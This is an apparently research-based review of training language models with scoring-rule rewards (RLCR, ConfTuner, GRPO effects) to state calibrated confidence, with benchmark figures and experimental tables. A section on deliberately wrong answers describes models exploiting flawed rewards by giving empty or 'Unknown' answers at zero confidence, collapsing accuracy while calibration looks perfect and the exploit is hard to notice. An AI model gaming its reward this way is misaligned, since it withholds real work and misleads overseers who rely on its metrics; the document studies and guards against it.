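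At least one model is an exception. By late November 2026, the second-ranked model on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 46.5%, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but a calibration error of only 20, compared with Gemini's 51. Its average confidence can't have been above 67%. Since the two models were about equally accurate, the difference in error probably comes from how their developers trained or configured them. The top-ranked model had a higher accuracy, 54.8%, but an error of 39. The older finding that models are overconfident on hard questions therefore still holds for most of them, though the size of the error now varies widely between models of similar accuracy.

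These figures probably exaggerate how overconfident models are in ordinary use. Questions entered the exam only if several leading models of the time had failed them, or had done no better than chance on the multiple-choice ones. Even a calibrated forecaster would look overconfident if judged only on days chosen because the forecasts had been wrong. This selection affects the figures most for the models used to screen the questions and for similar models, and less for models released later.

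A lower calibration error also doesn't mean that a model will decline to answer when it is unsure. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* that both models had much lower calibration errors on the exam than their predecessors. Yet o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

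Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers measure whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, a right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and a refusal doesn't change the total. Totals are scaled from −100 to 100. When the first version appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later the best score was 54, on a version that left out questions that had become too easy.

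That score belonged to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its score implies that it answered about 22% incorrectly. The published figures for Gemini imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. If each wrong answer had subtracted 3 points instead of 1, the same answers would have given Gemini about 45 and Claude about 2. When Claude didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

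## Turning a scoring rule into a training reward

A correctness reward does not depend on stated confidence, so Damani and colleagues added the Brier score to the reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

### How the reward works

In RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, then an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer against the key and sets *c* to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

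*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². A separate reward encourages the model to keep to the format.

The model answers each question many times (32 in these experiments), and the training procedure compares each response's reward with the average for that question. It then adjusts the weights to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. With only four responses, the comparison might look like this:

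| Response | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confident | 0.99 | +0.76 |
| Right, 60% confident | 0.84 | +0.61 |
| Wrong, 30% confident | −0.09 | −0.32 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | −0.81 | −1.04 |

Training reduces the probability of the confident error the most. For this one question, the ideal would be to state 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones. But the model often can't tell which answers are right, so the best number to state depends on how often similar answers are right.

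Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right. The expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*²
= 2*pq* − *q*²
= *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero when *q* = *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. Its average reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 30%, the first earns 0.36 on average and the second 0.09.

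Any given answer is either right or wrong, but Damani and colleagues note that a model with limited information and computation can still be uncertain which it is. In practice, *p* is the share of right answers among questions that look alike to the model, just as a forecaster's 70% refers to many days that looked alike on the weather maps.

This reward doesn't teach a model to abstain. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and earns at most 0, while an honest guess with any chance of being right earns more than 0 on average. A model trained this way should guess and report low confidence, which leaves users to decide which answers to ignore.

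### Deliberately wrong answers

A model rewarded with the Brier score alone can earn a perfect 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. An honest answer earns −*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is −0.25 when *p* is 0.5. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model they had already trained to answer questions. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration was perfect.

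Adding the correctness reward to the Brier score removes this exploit, but adding it to the logarithmic score does not. With the logarithmic score, a right answer earns 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one earns ln(1 − *q*). If the model has a 50% chance of getting a question right and honestly reports that, it earns 1 + ln 0.5 = 0.31 half the time and ln 0.5 = −0.69 the other half, for an average of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns ln 1 = 0, which is better.

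The table gives the expected reward for an honest answer under four rules, including the hybrid, a newer rule described below. Under all four, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | With Brier score | Hybrid | With logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.19 |
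| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, an honest answer has a lower expected reward than a deliberately wrong one whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%. Below 27%, the expected reward falls as the model becomes more likely to answer correctly.

Damani and colleagues prove that a reward avoids encouraging deliberate errors only if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence. The Brier version only just meets this condition, because both earn 0 at zero confidence. If a developer doubles the weight of the Brier term to get better calibration, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1, and a deliberate error earns more than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. With the logarithmic score, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the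 stated confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus for correctness is large enough.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tested whether models find this exploit in practice. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights on questions that require combining facts from several passages, after removing two of the passages at random. The questions are harder when the missing passages contained the evidence. The model's accuracy after training was:

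| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The ordinary Brier version barely reduced accuracy. The two exploitable rewards reduced it severely, and the proportional loss was greatest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some of the responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to zero with both exploitable rewards.

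The same rewards did much less harm on other data. With an easier set of mathematics problems, doubling the Brier term had almost no effect, even though the model could solve only about a third of the hardest ones and so had plenty to gain from giving up. Damani and colleagues also found that the harm depended on the data. In one task, they showed a model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next. The version trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the Brier version was right 34% of the time. When they trained on ordinary questions, the logarithmic version was only about three percentage points less accurate.

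Under a bad reward, a model can therefore score higher by making deliberate errors, but it may never learn to do so. Training can reinforce only responses that the model produces, and it may never try a deliberate error. If it does learn the exploit, developers may find it hard to notice. The model could give up on the hardest questions while improving on the rest, so its overall accuracy would still rise and its calibration would look excellent.

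Developers can use the logarithmic score safely if they give it less weight and rule out extreme confidences. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* multiplied it by about 0.19 and kept confidence between roughly 0.5% and 99.5%. With these settings, a right answer at the lowest permitted confidence earns about 0, the same as a wrong one. The resulting model was nearly as accurate as the model trained on correctness alone.

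### Weak incentives on hard questions

The Brier version is safe, but it rewards a model little for attempting hard questions. If the chance of being right is 10%, an honest attempt earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0 for giving up. Raising that chance to 20% adds 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A correctness reward adds 0.10 in both cases.

This happens because the reward for being right depends on the stated confidence. At confidence *q*, a right answer earns 2*q* more than a wrong one. A model that has learned to honestly say 10% gains only 0.2 points by finding the right answer, compared with 1 point under a correctness reward. As the model becomes better calibrated on hard questions, it gains less from solving them.

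The hybrid rule makes this worse. It gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. An honest answer then earns *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) on average, which at *p* = 0.1 is about 0.005, half the Brier figure. The hybrid meets the condition against deliberate errors, but its reward for effort is so small that a little training noise could outweigh it. On the difficult mathematics problems, the model trained with the hybrid got 33% of the easy ones right, compared with 51% for the model trained with the Brier rule. The weak incentive may explain this, but it is one result from one small model, and on the other three datasets the hybrid was within three percentage points of the model trained on correctness alone.

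In return, the hybrid deters overconfidence more strongly. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence loses 0.98 points under the Brier version and 3.6 under the hybrid. The Brier penalty for misstating confidence is symmetrical. If the real chance is 50%, saying 70% and saying 30% each lower the expected reward by 0.04. Under the hybrid, saying 70% lowers it by 0.055 and saying 30% by only 0.032, so a model that is unsure how accurate it is does better to err on the low side. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* also constructs rules with the opposite bias, and its experiments broadly confirm that a model's errors tend in the direction the rule favors.

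A developer who wants the model to put more effort into hard questions can instead reduce the weight of the Brier term. Halving the weight raises the expected reward at *p* = 0.1 from 0.01 to 0.055, but it also halves the penalty for misstating confidence. The developer therefore has to decide whether effort on hard questions or accurately stated confidence matters more.

### Averaging over risk thresholds

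The benchmark scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed also leads to the same reward. Each question comes with a confidence target *t*, and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train on this scoring directly. They drew a random target for each question, told the model the target, and scored the response accordingly. The model refused about as often at low targets as at high ones, and it refused too often even when errors carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the noise that random targets added to training.

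They then asked the model for a confidence instead and averaged its score over all targets. The model counted as answering when its confidence reached the target and as abstaining otherwise. They also rescaled the points so that a right answer always earns 1, an error −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. As with the benchmark score, spreading the targets evenly between 0 and 1 makes the average a Brier-type score, and with these points it is exactly the RLCR reward.

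Without the rescaling, the same average gives the hybrid rule. A right answer earns 1 point at every target below *q*, so its average score is *q*. A wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points at each of those targets, so its average score is *q* + ln(1 − *q*). An error at a target of 0.99 loses 99 points, which is why the hybrid rule penalizes confident errors so heavily.

Wu and colleagues also tried concentrating the targets near 0 and 1 instead of spreading them evenly, which produces a logarithmic reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* proves that every smooth reward that favors honest confidence without favoring deliberate errors is a weighted average of this sort, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing which users matter most. The builder who covers fresh concrete at a 10% chance of rain needs accurate probabilities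 near 10%, while someone who acts only on near-certain answers needs them near 100%.

### Scoring every possible number

Reinforcement learning can score only the numbers that the model writes. If the model writes 95% in all 32 responses, the rewards don't show that 60% would have scored higher. This is an obstacle for models that begin by stating near-maximum confidence almost every time.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores the probabilities that the model assigns to the 101 tokens from 0 to 100 just before it writes its confidence. ConfTuner calculates the Brier penalty for each token and averages the penalties, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the model gives "90" a probability of 60% and "50" a probability of 40%, and its answer is wrong. The penalty is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. Training can reduce this penalty by moving probability from "90" to "50", or to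 "10", even if the model would never have written "10" on its own.

Li and colleagues prove that the expected penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token nearest the model's real chance of being right. If that chance is 0.667, the token is "67".

ConfTuner trains only the stated confidence. The model has already given its answer when ConfTuner calculates the penalty, so the penalty directly rewards neither a deliberate error nor a better answer. Damani and colleagues got a similar result in reinforcement learning, where accuracy no longer collapsed once they applied the Brier-only reward to just the analysis and confidence, and not to the reasoning and answer.

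### Several answers at once

A single answer with a confidence doesn't tell the user what else might be true. A doctor who reads "tuberculosis, 40%" would also want to know what accounts for the other 60%. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to give several different answers, each with its own confidence. In one example, the model lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30% for a patient who is feverish, underweight and coughing up blood.

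The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. If tuberculosis is the only right answer, the list earns 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.82. When a question has only one right answer, the format reward requires the confidences to add up to no more than 100%. Medical questions in this dataset can have several acceptable diagnoses, and then the confidences may add up to more.

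The incentive on hard questions is stronger than in RLCR because the reward averages the squared errors over the list but counts each right answer in full. In a list of three, an answer with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 − 0.09/3 = 0.07 to the expected reward, seven times the 0.01 it would earn alone.

### How the optimizer can break the incentive

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if the training procedure aims to maximize the average reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used procedure, changes the rewards before training on them. Like the procedure described above, it subtracts the group's average from each reward, but it then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they vary.

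Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division can make a model severely overconfident. They studied predictions of random events, such as whether interfering with a gene will strongly affect a cell. The data contain one outcome per question, so every response in a group is scored against the same outcome.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, half of the responses say 70% and the other half say 90%. The reward is the negative Brier penalty. For the responses that say 90%, the training signal is:

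| | Event happens (70% of cases) | It doesn't (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from group average | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| After dividing by standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Before the division, the occasional large loss outweighs the frequent small gains, so the model learns to prefer 70%. After the division, the loss is no larger than a gain, so the model learns to prefer 90%, which is closer to the outcome more often. A linear score rewards exaggeration for the same reason. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two responses, the division always leaves just the sign of the difference between their rewards.

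Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability that training aims for instead of the true one. In a large group, it is the true probability of each outcome divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.16, so the target is

(0.7/0.04) / (0.7/0.04 + 0.3/0.16) = 0.90.

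The target also changes as the model's responses move toward it. Once half of the responses say 90% and half say 99%, the same formula gives a target of 98%. Ye and colleagues note that with more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another.

Bereket and Leskovec saw this drift in a simulation with 20 kinds of event, each with its own true frequency. GRPO pushed every prediction to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values available. In the gene experiment, a language model trained with GRPO had an ECE of 0.29, compared with 0.04 when they left out the division. The share of predictions on the correct side of 50% was almost the same in both cases, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

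Leaving out the division fixes the problem. Subtracting the group's average is harmless, because on average it only shrinks the signal, by a quarter in a group of four. Two other common procedures, PPO and RLOO, don't divide by the standard deviation and also gave well-calibrated predictions. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. Wu and colleagues found that when the reward is correctness, the critic's final prediction is a good measure of confidence, because the critic learns by minimizing squared error.

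The distortion should be milder when a model answers questions and rates its own answers, because a group then usually contains both right and wrong answers, and the same standard deviation applies to all of them. But if the model gives the same answer every time, as it might with a common misconception, the answers are all right or all wrong, and the problem returns. Damani and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation, and neither did *On the effectiveness of reward functions*.

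However, dividing rewards by their standard deviation would have amplified the weak training signal from hard questions, where the model states low confidence and rewards vary little. Omitting this step leaves that signal weak.

### Learning from one outcome at a time

Each calibration reward depends on a single outcome. People seem to learn little from such scores, but training adds up the effects of many of them.

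If a model gets 70% of a set of questions right, saying 90% earns more than saying 70% on each question it gets right, but saying 70% earns more on average. That advantage is only 0.04 points per question, and it takes about 84 independent questions to reach twice its standard error. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions, compared with the 1,462 forecasts in the Philadelphia record. The 32 responses to each question add less evidence than 32 independent questions would, because they often give the same answer and are then right or wrong together.

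Training changes weights that the network uses for every question, so what the model learns from one outcome also affects its answers to questions it processes in a similar way, not just those given the same stated probability, as in a reliability diagram. This can improve resolution as well as calibration. A model that gets half its answers right and always says 50% receives an average reward of 0.25. If it can separate those answers into two equal groups, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%, and states those probabilities, its average reward rises to 0.41. Calibration feedback did little to help people make such distinctions, but a calibration reward increases with each one the model learns.

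The right confidence also changes during training as the model gets better at answering the questions. Saying 40% may be accurate at the start and too cautious by the end. Damani and colleagues suggest that having to keep adjusting could make the learned confidence more robust on new kinds of questions. But the averaging covers only the training questions, so a model that has learned when to say 70% about trivia has had no feedback on whether 70% is right for its answers about medicine.

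## What scoring-rule training has achieved in experiments

Calibration rewards have greatly reduced overconfidence in small language models, usually with little loss of accuracy. On questions like those in training, a model's stated confidence can come close to its accuracy. Its confidence usually becomes better calibrated on unfamiliar subjects too, but often remains too inaccurate to use as a probability.

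### The experiments

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. They removed one or both of the relevant passages from some questions, which made many of them hard to answer. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. For each task they also trained a copy on correctness alone and tried several ways of getting a confidence estimate from it, including using a separate network to predict whether its answers were right.

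In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) reran the mathematics experiment with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights and harder test problems. Their method, RL-ARC, has the model state its confidence in its reasoning and in its answer separately. It adds one penalty to the RLCR reward when the answer is right but the two confidences differ, and another when the answer is wrong but confidence in the reasoning is high. Puri and colleagues applied RLCR to medical diagnosis and programming with Qwen3-8B. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 17,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems.

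Other experiments trained only the model's stated confidence. Li and colleagues used ConfTuner to train three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on HotpotQA questions. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on trivia questions. The model answered each question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the reward was a logarithmic score with the extreme values cut off. The researchers report that calibration improved substantially and that the improvement carried over to unseen tasks.

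In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) compared a Brier reward with one based on how much a model's answers vary. For each training question, they sampled several answers from Qwen2.5-7B and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They converted this variation into a probability of error, using a correction fitted to held-out questions, and rewarded the model for stating a number close to that probability. The model thus learns to estimate in one attempt the uncertainty that would otherwise be measured by repeated sampling.

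The first number in each table cell is for a comparison model, and the second is for the model trained with the method named. The comparison model had been trained on correctness alone in the first nine rows and had no extra training in the last five.

| Method and training task | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA | 63.0 → 62.1 | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
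| RLCR, mathematics | 72.9 → 72.7 | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.28 → 0.17 | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| RLCR rerun, mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 → 54.8 | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.41 → 0.25 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| RLCR rerun, mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 66.6 → 66.0 | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.17 | 0.66 → 0.76 | 0.48 → 0.22 |
| RL-ARC, mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 → 56.5 | 0.40 → 0.18 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.45 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.16 |
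| RL-ARC, mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 66.6 → 66.1 | 0.32 → 0.15 | 0.31 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.83 | 0.48 → 0.17 |
| RLCR, medical diagnosis | 50 → 55 | 0.34 → 0.02 | 0.35 → 0.24 | – | – |
| RLCR, programming | 29 → 27 | 0.56 → 0.53 | 0.55 → 0.53 | – | – |
| Averaged risk thresholds, mathematics | 36.1 → 39.5 | 0.56 → 0.18 | 0.52 → 0.16 | 0.79 → 0.90 | 0.82 → 0.46 |
| ConfTuner, HotpotQA, Llama | – | 0.48 → 0.04 | – | – | 0.23 → 0.13 |
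| ConfTuner, HotpotQA, Qwen | – | 0.63 → 0.42 | – | – | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| ConfTuner, HotpotQA, Ministral | – | 0.68 → 0.10 | – | – | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| Brier reward, trivia and search questions | – | 0.42 → 0.16 | – | 0.52 → 0.83 | 0.32 → 0.33 |
| Sampling-based target, same questions | – | 0.42 → 0.07 | – | 0.52 → 0.82 | 0.32 → 0.03 |

The two numbers in a cell can be compared with each other, but numbers in different rows often can't, because the rows use questions of different difficulty and different new tasks. The ninth row is from Wu and colleagues, who used a smoothed version of ECE. In their figure for new tasks, the starting value is the untrained model's.

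One large experiment doesn't fit in the table. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, scored the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options rather than a number it writes. The model reasons briefly about a multiple-choice question, and the training procedure then applies the Brier score to the probabilities of all the options. They tested four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion weights on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with up to ten options. Their Brier score runs from 0 to 2, like Brier's original. Instead of reporting AUROC, they discard the least confident answers step by step and report the average error rate among those that remain.

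### The cost in accuracy

Adding the Brier score to a correctness reward usually lowers a model's accuracy on the tasks it trains on by two percentage points or less. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* gives the most detailed evidence. It divides four datasets into ten groups by dataset and difficulty. Training with the Brier score gave lower accuracy than training on correctness alone in nine of the groups, but the average loss across all ten was only 0.9 points.

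Larger losses of accuracy also occur. When Lee and Lee trained a Llama model that had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy on mathematics was 52.1% after RLCR and 59.5% after training on correctness alone. With RL-ARC, the loss was about three points. Wu and colleagues found gains of 3.4 points on BeyondAIME and of 5.0 and 1.3 points on two years of a mathematics competition, but these tests are small.

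The calibration reward doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on new tasks and may improve it. Damani and colleagues and Lee and Lee together report six comparisons between RLCR and correctness-only training on new tasks. RLCR was more accurate in four, by 1.7 to 4.1 points, and less accurate in two, by 1.6 points each. One possible reason is that a model trained only on correctness adapts more narrowly to its training task, but neither paper tests this.

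Preparing a model to discuss its uncertainty before applying RLCR can lower its accuracy, even when RLCR alone raises it. Damani and colleagues first trained one copy of their model on 500 examples of such discussion written by DeepSeek-R1, and then applied RLCR to mathematics. This copy had the best calibration of all their mathematics models, both on mathematics and on other subjects. But its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the preparation and 47.8% before any training. They suspect that the preparation made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

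Developers can avoid the problem by training the confidence separately. Jenane and colleagues put everything the model learned about confidence into a small set of additional weights, which they can switch on after the model has answered, so the answers don't change. But this training can't improve the answers either, so a developer who wants better answers as well needs a second round of training.

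Gao and colleagues found that scoring-rule training can raise or lower accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 2.6 to 4.1 points higher than after correctness training. When they trained models to judge whether proposed solutions to school mathematics problems were right, the smallest model became better at giving its errors low confidence but 2.7 points less accurate. A follow-up with more training runs confirmed the drop in accuracy. This tradeoff may suit someone who acts only on confident answers, but it leaves someone who has to use every answer worse off.

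### Lower confidence or better discrimination

A model can greatly improve its ECE by always stating its average accuracy, so the large improvements in ECE don't by themselves show that models have learned to recognize their errors. In the medical experiment, the trained model gave an accepted diagnosis 55% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. Its Brier score was 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.2475 it would have scored by saying 55% for every patient. The model's confidence was about right on average, but it gave a doctor very little help in deciding which diagnoses to doubt.

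The HotpotQA result is somewhat better. Always stating 62% would have given a Brier score of 0.235, and the RLCR model scored 0.21, an improvement of about a tenth. The Philadelphia forecasters improved on the score from always forecasting their base rate by about as much at 36 to 48 hours, and by four times as much at 12 to 24 hours. On BeyondAIME, the model trained by Wu and colleagues improved on its base-rate score by a third. Mathematics may be a favorable subject, because a long solution can contain signs of error that a half-remembered fact doesn't. Wu and colleagues found that the PPO critic's estimate dropped when the model ran into a contradiction and rose when the model verified a result.

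AUROC also rose in every row of the table that reports it, but the starting point was unusually low. After correctness training on HotpotQA, the model had an accuracy of 63%, an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that always states 100% confidence would have the same figures at that accuracy. Any variation in confidence even loosely related to correctness would have raised the AUROC.

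The average token probability of the same model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 that RLCR achieved. These probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but a correction fitted to held-out questions could have lowered them without changing their order. On HotpotQA, then, RLCR seems mainly to have taught the model to state information that was already in its token probabilities. Lee and Lee's experiment with Qwen3-8B is better evidence that training can add resolution. On mathematics, token probabilities and RLCR both had an AUROC of 0.76, while RL-ARC reached 0.83.

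Gao and colleagues tested whether the choice of scoring rule matters, or only that training scores the probabilities directly. They replaced the Brier score with a linear one and left everything else unchanged. The Brier version ranked its errors better in three of four comparisons, and accuracy didn't differ in any of them. The models trained on the linear score gave more extreme probabilities, as a forecaster would under the same score. After ordinary correctness training on MMLU-Pro, the models gave a probability of at least 99% to more than 60% of their wrong answers. After training with the Brier score, they did so for about 1% or less.

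### New subjects and new formats

In all but one row of the table, errors on new tasks were smaller after training, but most were still large. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 on any set of questions. After RLCR training on HotpotQA, the model scored 0.21 on six unfamiliar sets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science. After RLCR training on mathematics, it scored 0.28 on unfamiliar subjects, which is worse than if it had always said 50%. In Lee and Lee's reruns on mathematics, RLCR scored between 0.26 and 0.30 on new tasks, and RL-ARC between 0.23 and 0.26.

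Much of the gain on new tasks comes from lower confidence alone. RL-ARC reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B on new tasks from 0.49 before training to 0.16, but AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.54, barely better than chance. RL-ARC's penalties may contribute to the lower confidence. If both have the same weight as the Brier term, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 40%. The reward is therefore no longer proper, although its bias helps an overconfident model. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty on wrong answers, ECE on new tasks was 0.15, compared with 0.20 for plain RLCR, while AUROC was slightly lower. Qwen3-8B's AUROC on new tasks improved more, from 0.65 before training to 0.69 with RL-ARC, whereas training on correctness alone lowered it to 0.55.

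Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics model on the factual questions of SimpleQA, of which it could answer only about 6%. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, and they conclude that models can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge. The rise supports part of that claim, since the model became better at telling its few right answers from the rest, even outside mathematics. But its Brier score was 0.34, when stating 6% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.05, so it had not learned how low its confidence should be on a subject it knew little about.

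The St. Louis forecasters had a similar difficulty when they switched from their usual forecast to forecasting the chance of rain anywhere in the area. Some of their probabilities also contradicted each other. Damani and colleagues found a comparable inconsistency in their RLCR model when they sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar tasks.

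The forecasters seem to have answered an unfamiliar question as if it were the familiar one. A language model that moves to a new subject, by contrast, still has to judge whether its answer is right, but its accuracy changes by an amount it cannot observe. If its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones, a few hundred graded answers in the new subject would be enough to recalibrate its confidence. If its confidence barely separates them, with an AUROC near 0.5 as for Qwen2.5-7B in Lee and Lee's experiment, recalibration would just set every confidence to the base rate.

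The worst transfer result may exaggerate the problem. Jenane and colleagues found that a Brier reward reduced ECE on trivia and search questions but left it at 0.33 on school mathematics, while asking the untrained model to reason about its uncertainty gave 0.22. They trained with GRPO, and all the responses in a group rated the same fixed answer. In that setup, GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation pushes confidence toward 0% or 100%, so if they kept the division, it put the Brier reward at a disadvantage. The division would not have distorted training on the sampling-based target in the same way, because that target is a fixed number for each question and not a chance outcome. Training on that target gave an ECE of 0.03 on mathematics, the best transfer result in the table, but this comes from one model and one new task, and AUROC there was no higher than with the Brier reward.

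Changing the format of the confidence statement seems to reduce performance less than changing the subject. Li and colleagues trained models to state percentages and then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead. The trained models still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the alternatives did, though slightly less well than with percentages. Some loss was inevitable, because three words can't convey as many distinctions as a hundred numbers. The test could not measure calibration, because nobody had defined what probability "medium" stands for.

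Puri and colleagues' model was less well calibrated when it listed three answers to HotpotQA questions with missing passages. Its confidence in the first answer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give only one answer. The three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the list contained the right answer less than 30% of the time. Lower totals would in principle have earned more reward, but the model rarely produced them during training.

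### Recalibration and repeated sampling

Temperature scaling, the usual way to recalibrate a language model after training, makes all of the model's probabilities more or less extreme using a single constant fitted to held-out questions. It can correct the overall level of confidence, but it can't change which answers the model is more confident about when there are two answer options, and it changes this only slightly when there are more.

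Gao and colleagues made the fairest comparison. They trained the same models on either correctness or the Brier score, using the same questions, number of updates and number of responses per question, and then applied temperature scaling to both versions. In all four MMLU-Pro comparisons, the models trained on the Brier score had better Brier scores, and their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. With the ideal confidence threshold, they could answer an additional 12 to 38 percentage points of the questions while keeping errors to 20%.

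That figure assumes the developer already knows which test answers are right. Gao and colleagues therefore also chose thresholds using a separate set of 1,000 questions, and accepted a threshold only if they could be 90% sure that its error rate was at most 20%. With the Brier score, they found such a threshold in every training run of the three larger models and in one of three runs of the smallest. With correctness training and temperature scaling, they found no such threshold in any of 12 runs.

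A stronger form of recalibration trains a separate network to judge the answers. On familiar questions, this works about as well as a calibration reward. On mathematics, the separate networks that Damani and colleagues trained matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.67. On HotpotQA, RLCR was slightly ahead on both measures. Lee and Lee's estimator also had a higher AUROC than RLCR on mathematics. On new tasks, RLCR did better in nearly every comparison. After training on HotpotQA, for example, the separate networks had ECEs of 0.24 and 0.33 on new tasks, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. A separate network of this kind also takes as much compute to run as the original model.

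The critic from PPO training takes less compute to use as a judge, because it already exists when training ends. Its calibration error was lower than that of the written confidence on BeyondAIME (0.06 compared with 0.18) but higher on SimpleQA (0.67 compared with 0.46). Judges trained on one subject seem to learn what a right answer looks like in that subject, which helps less in other subjects.

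Repeated sampling can give fairly good confidence estimates without further training, but the developer has to ask the same question many times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that this gave Llama-3-8B an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82 on trivia, compared with 0.35 and 0.59 when they simply asked the model for its confidence.

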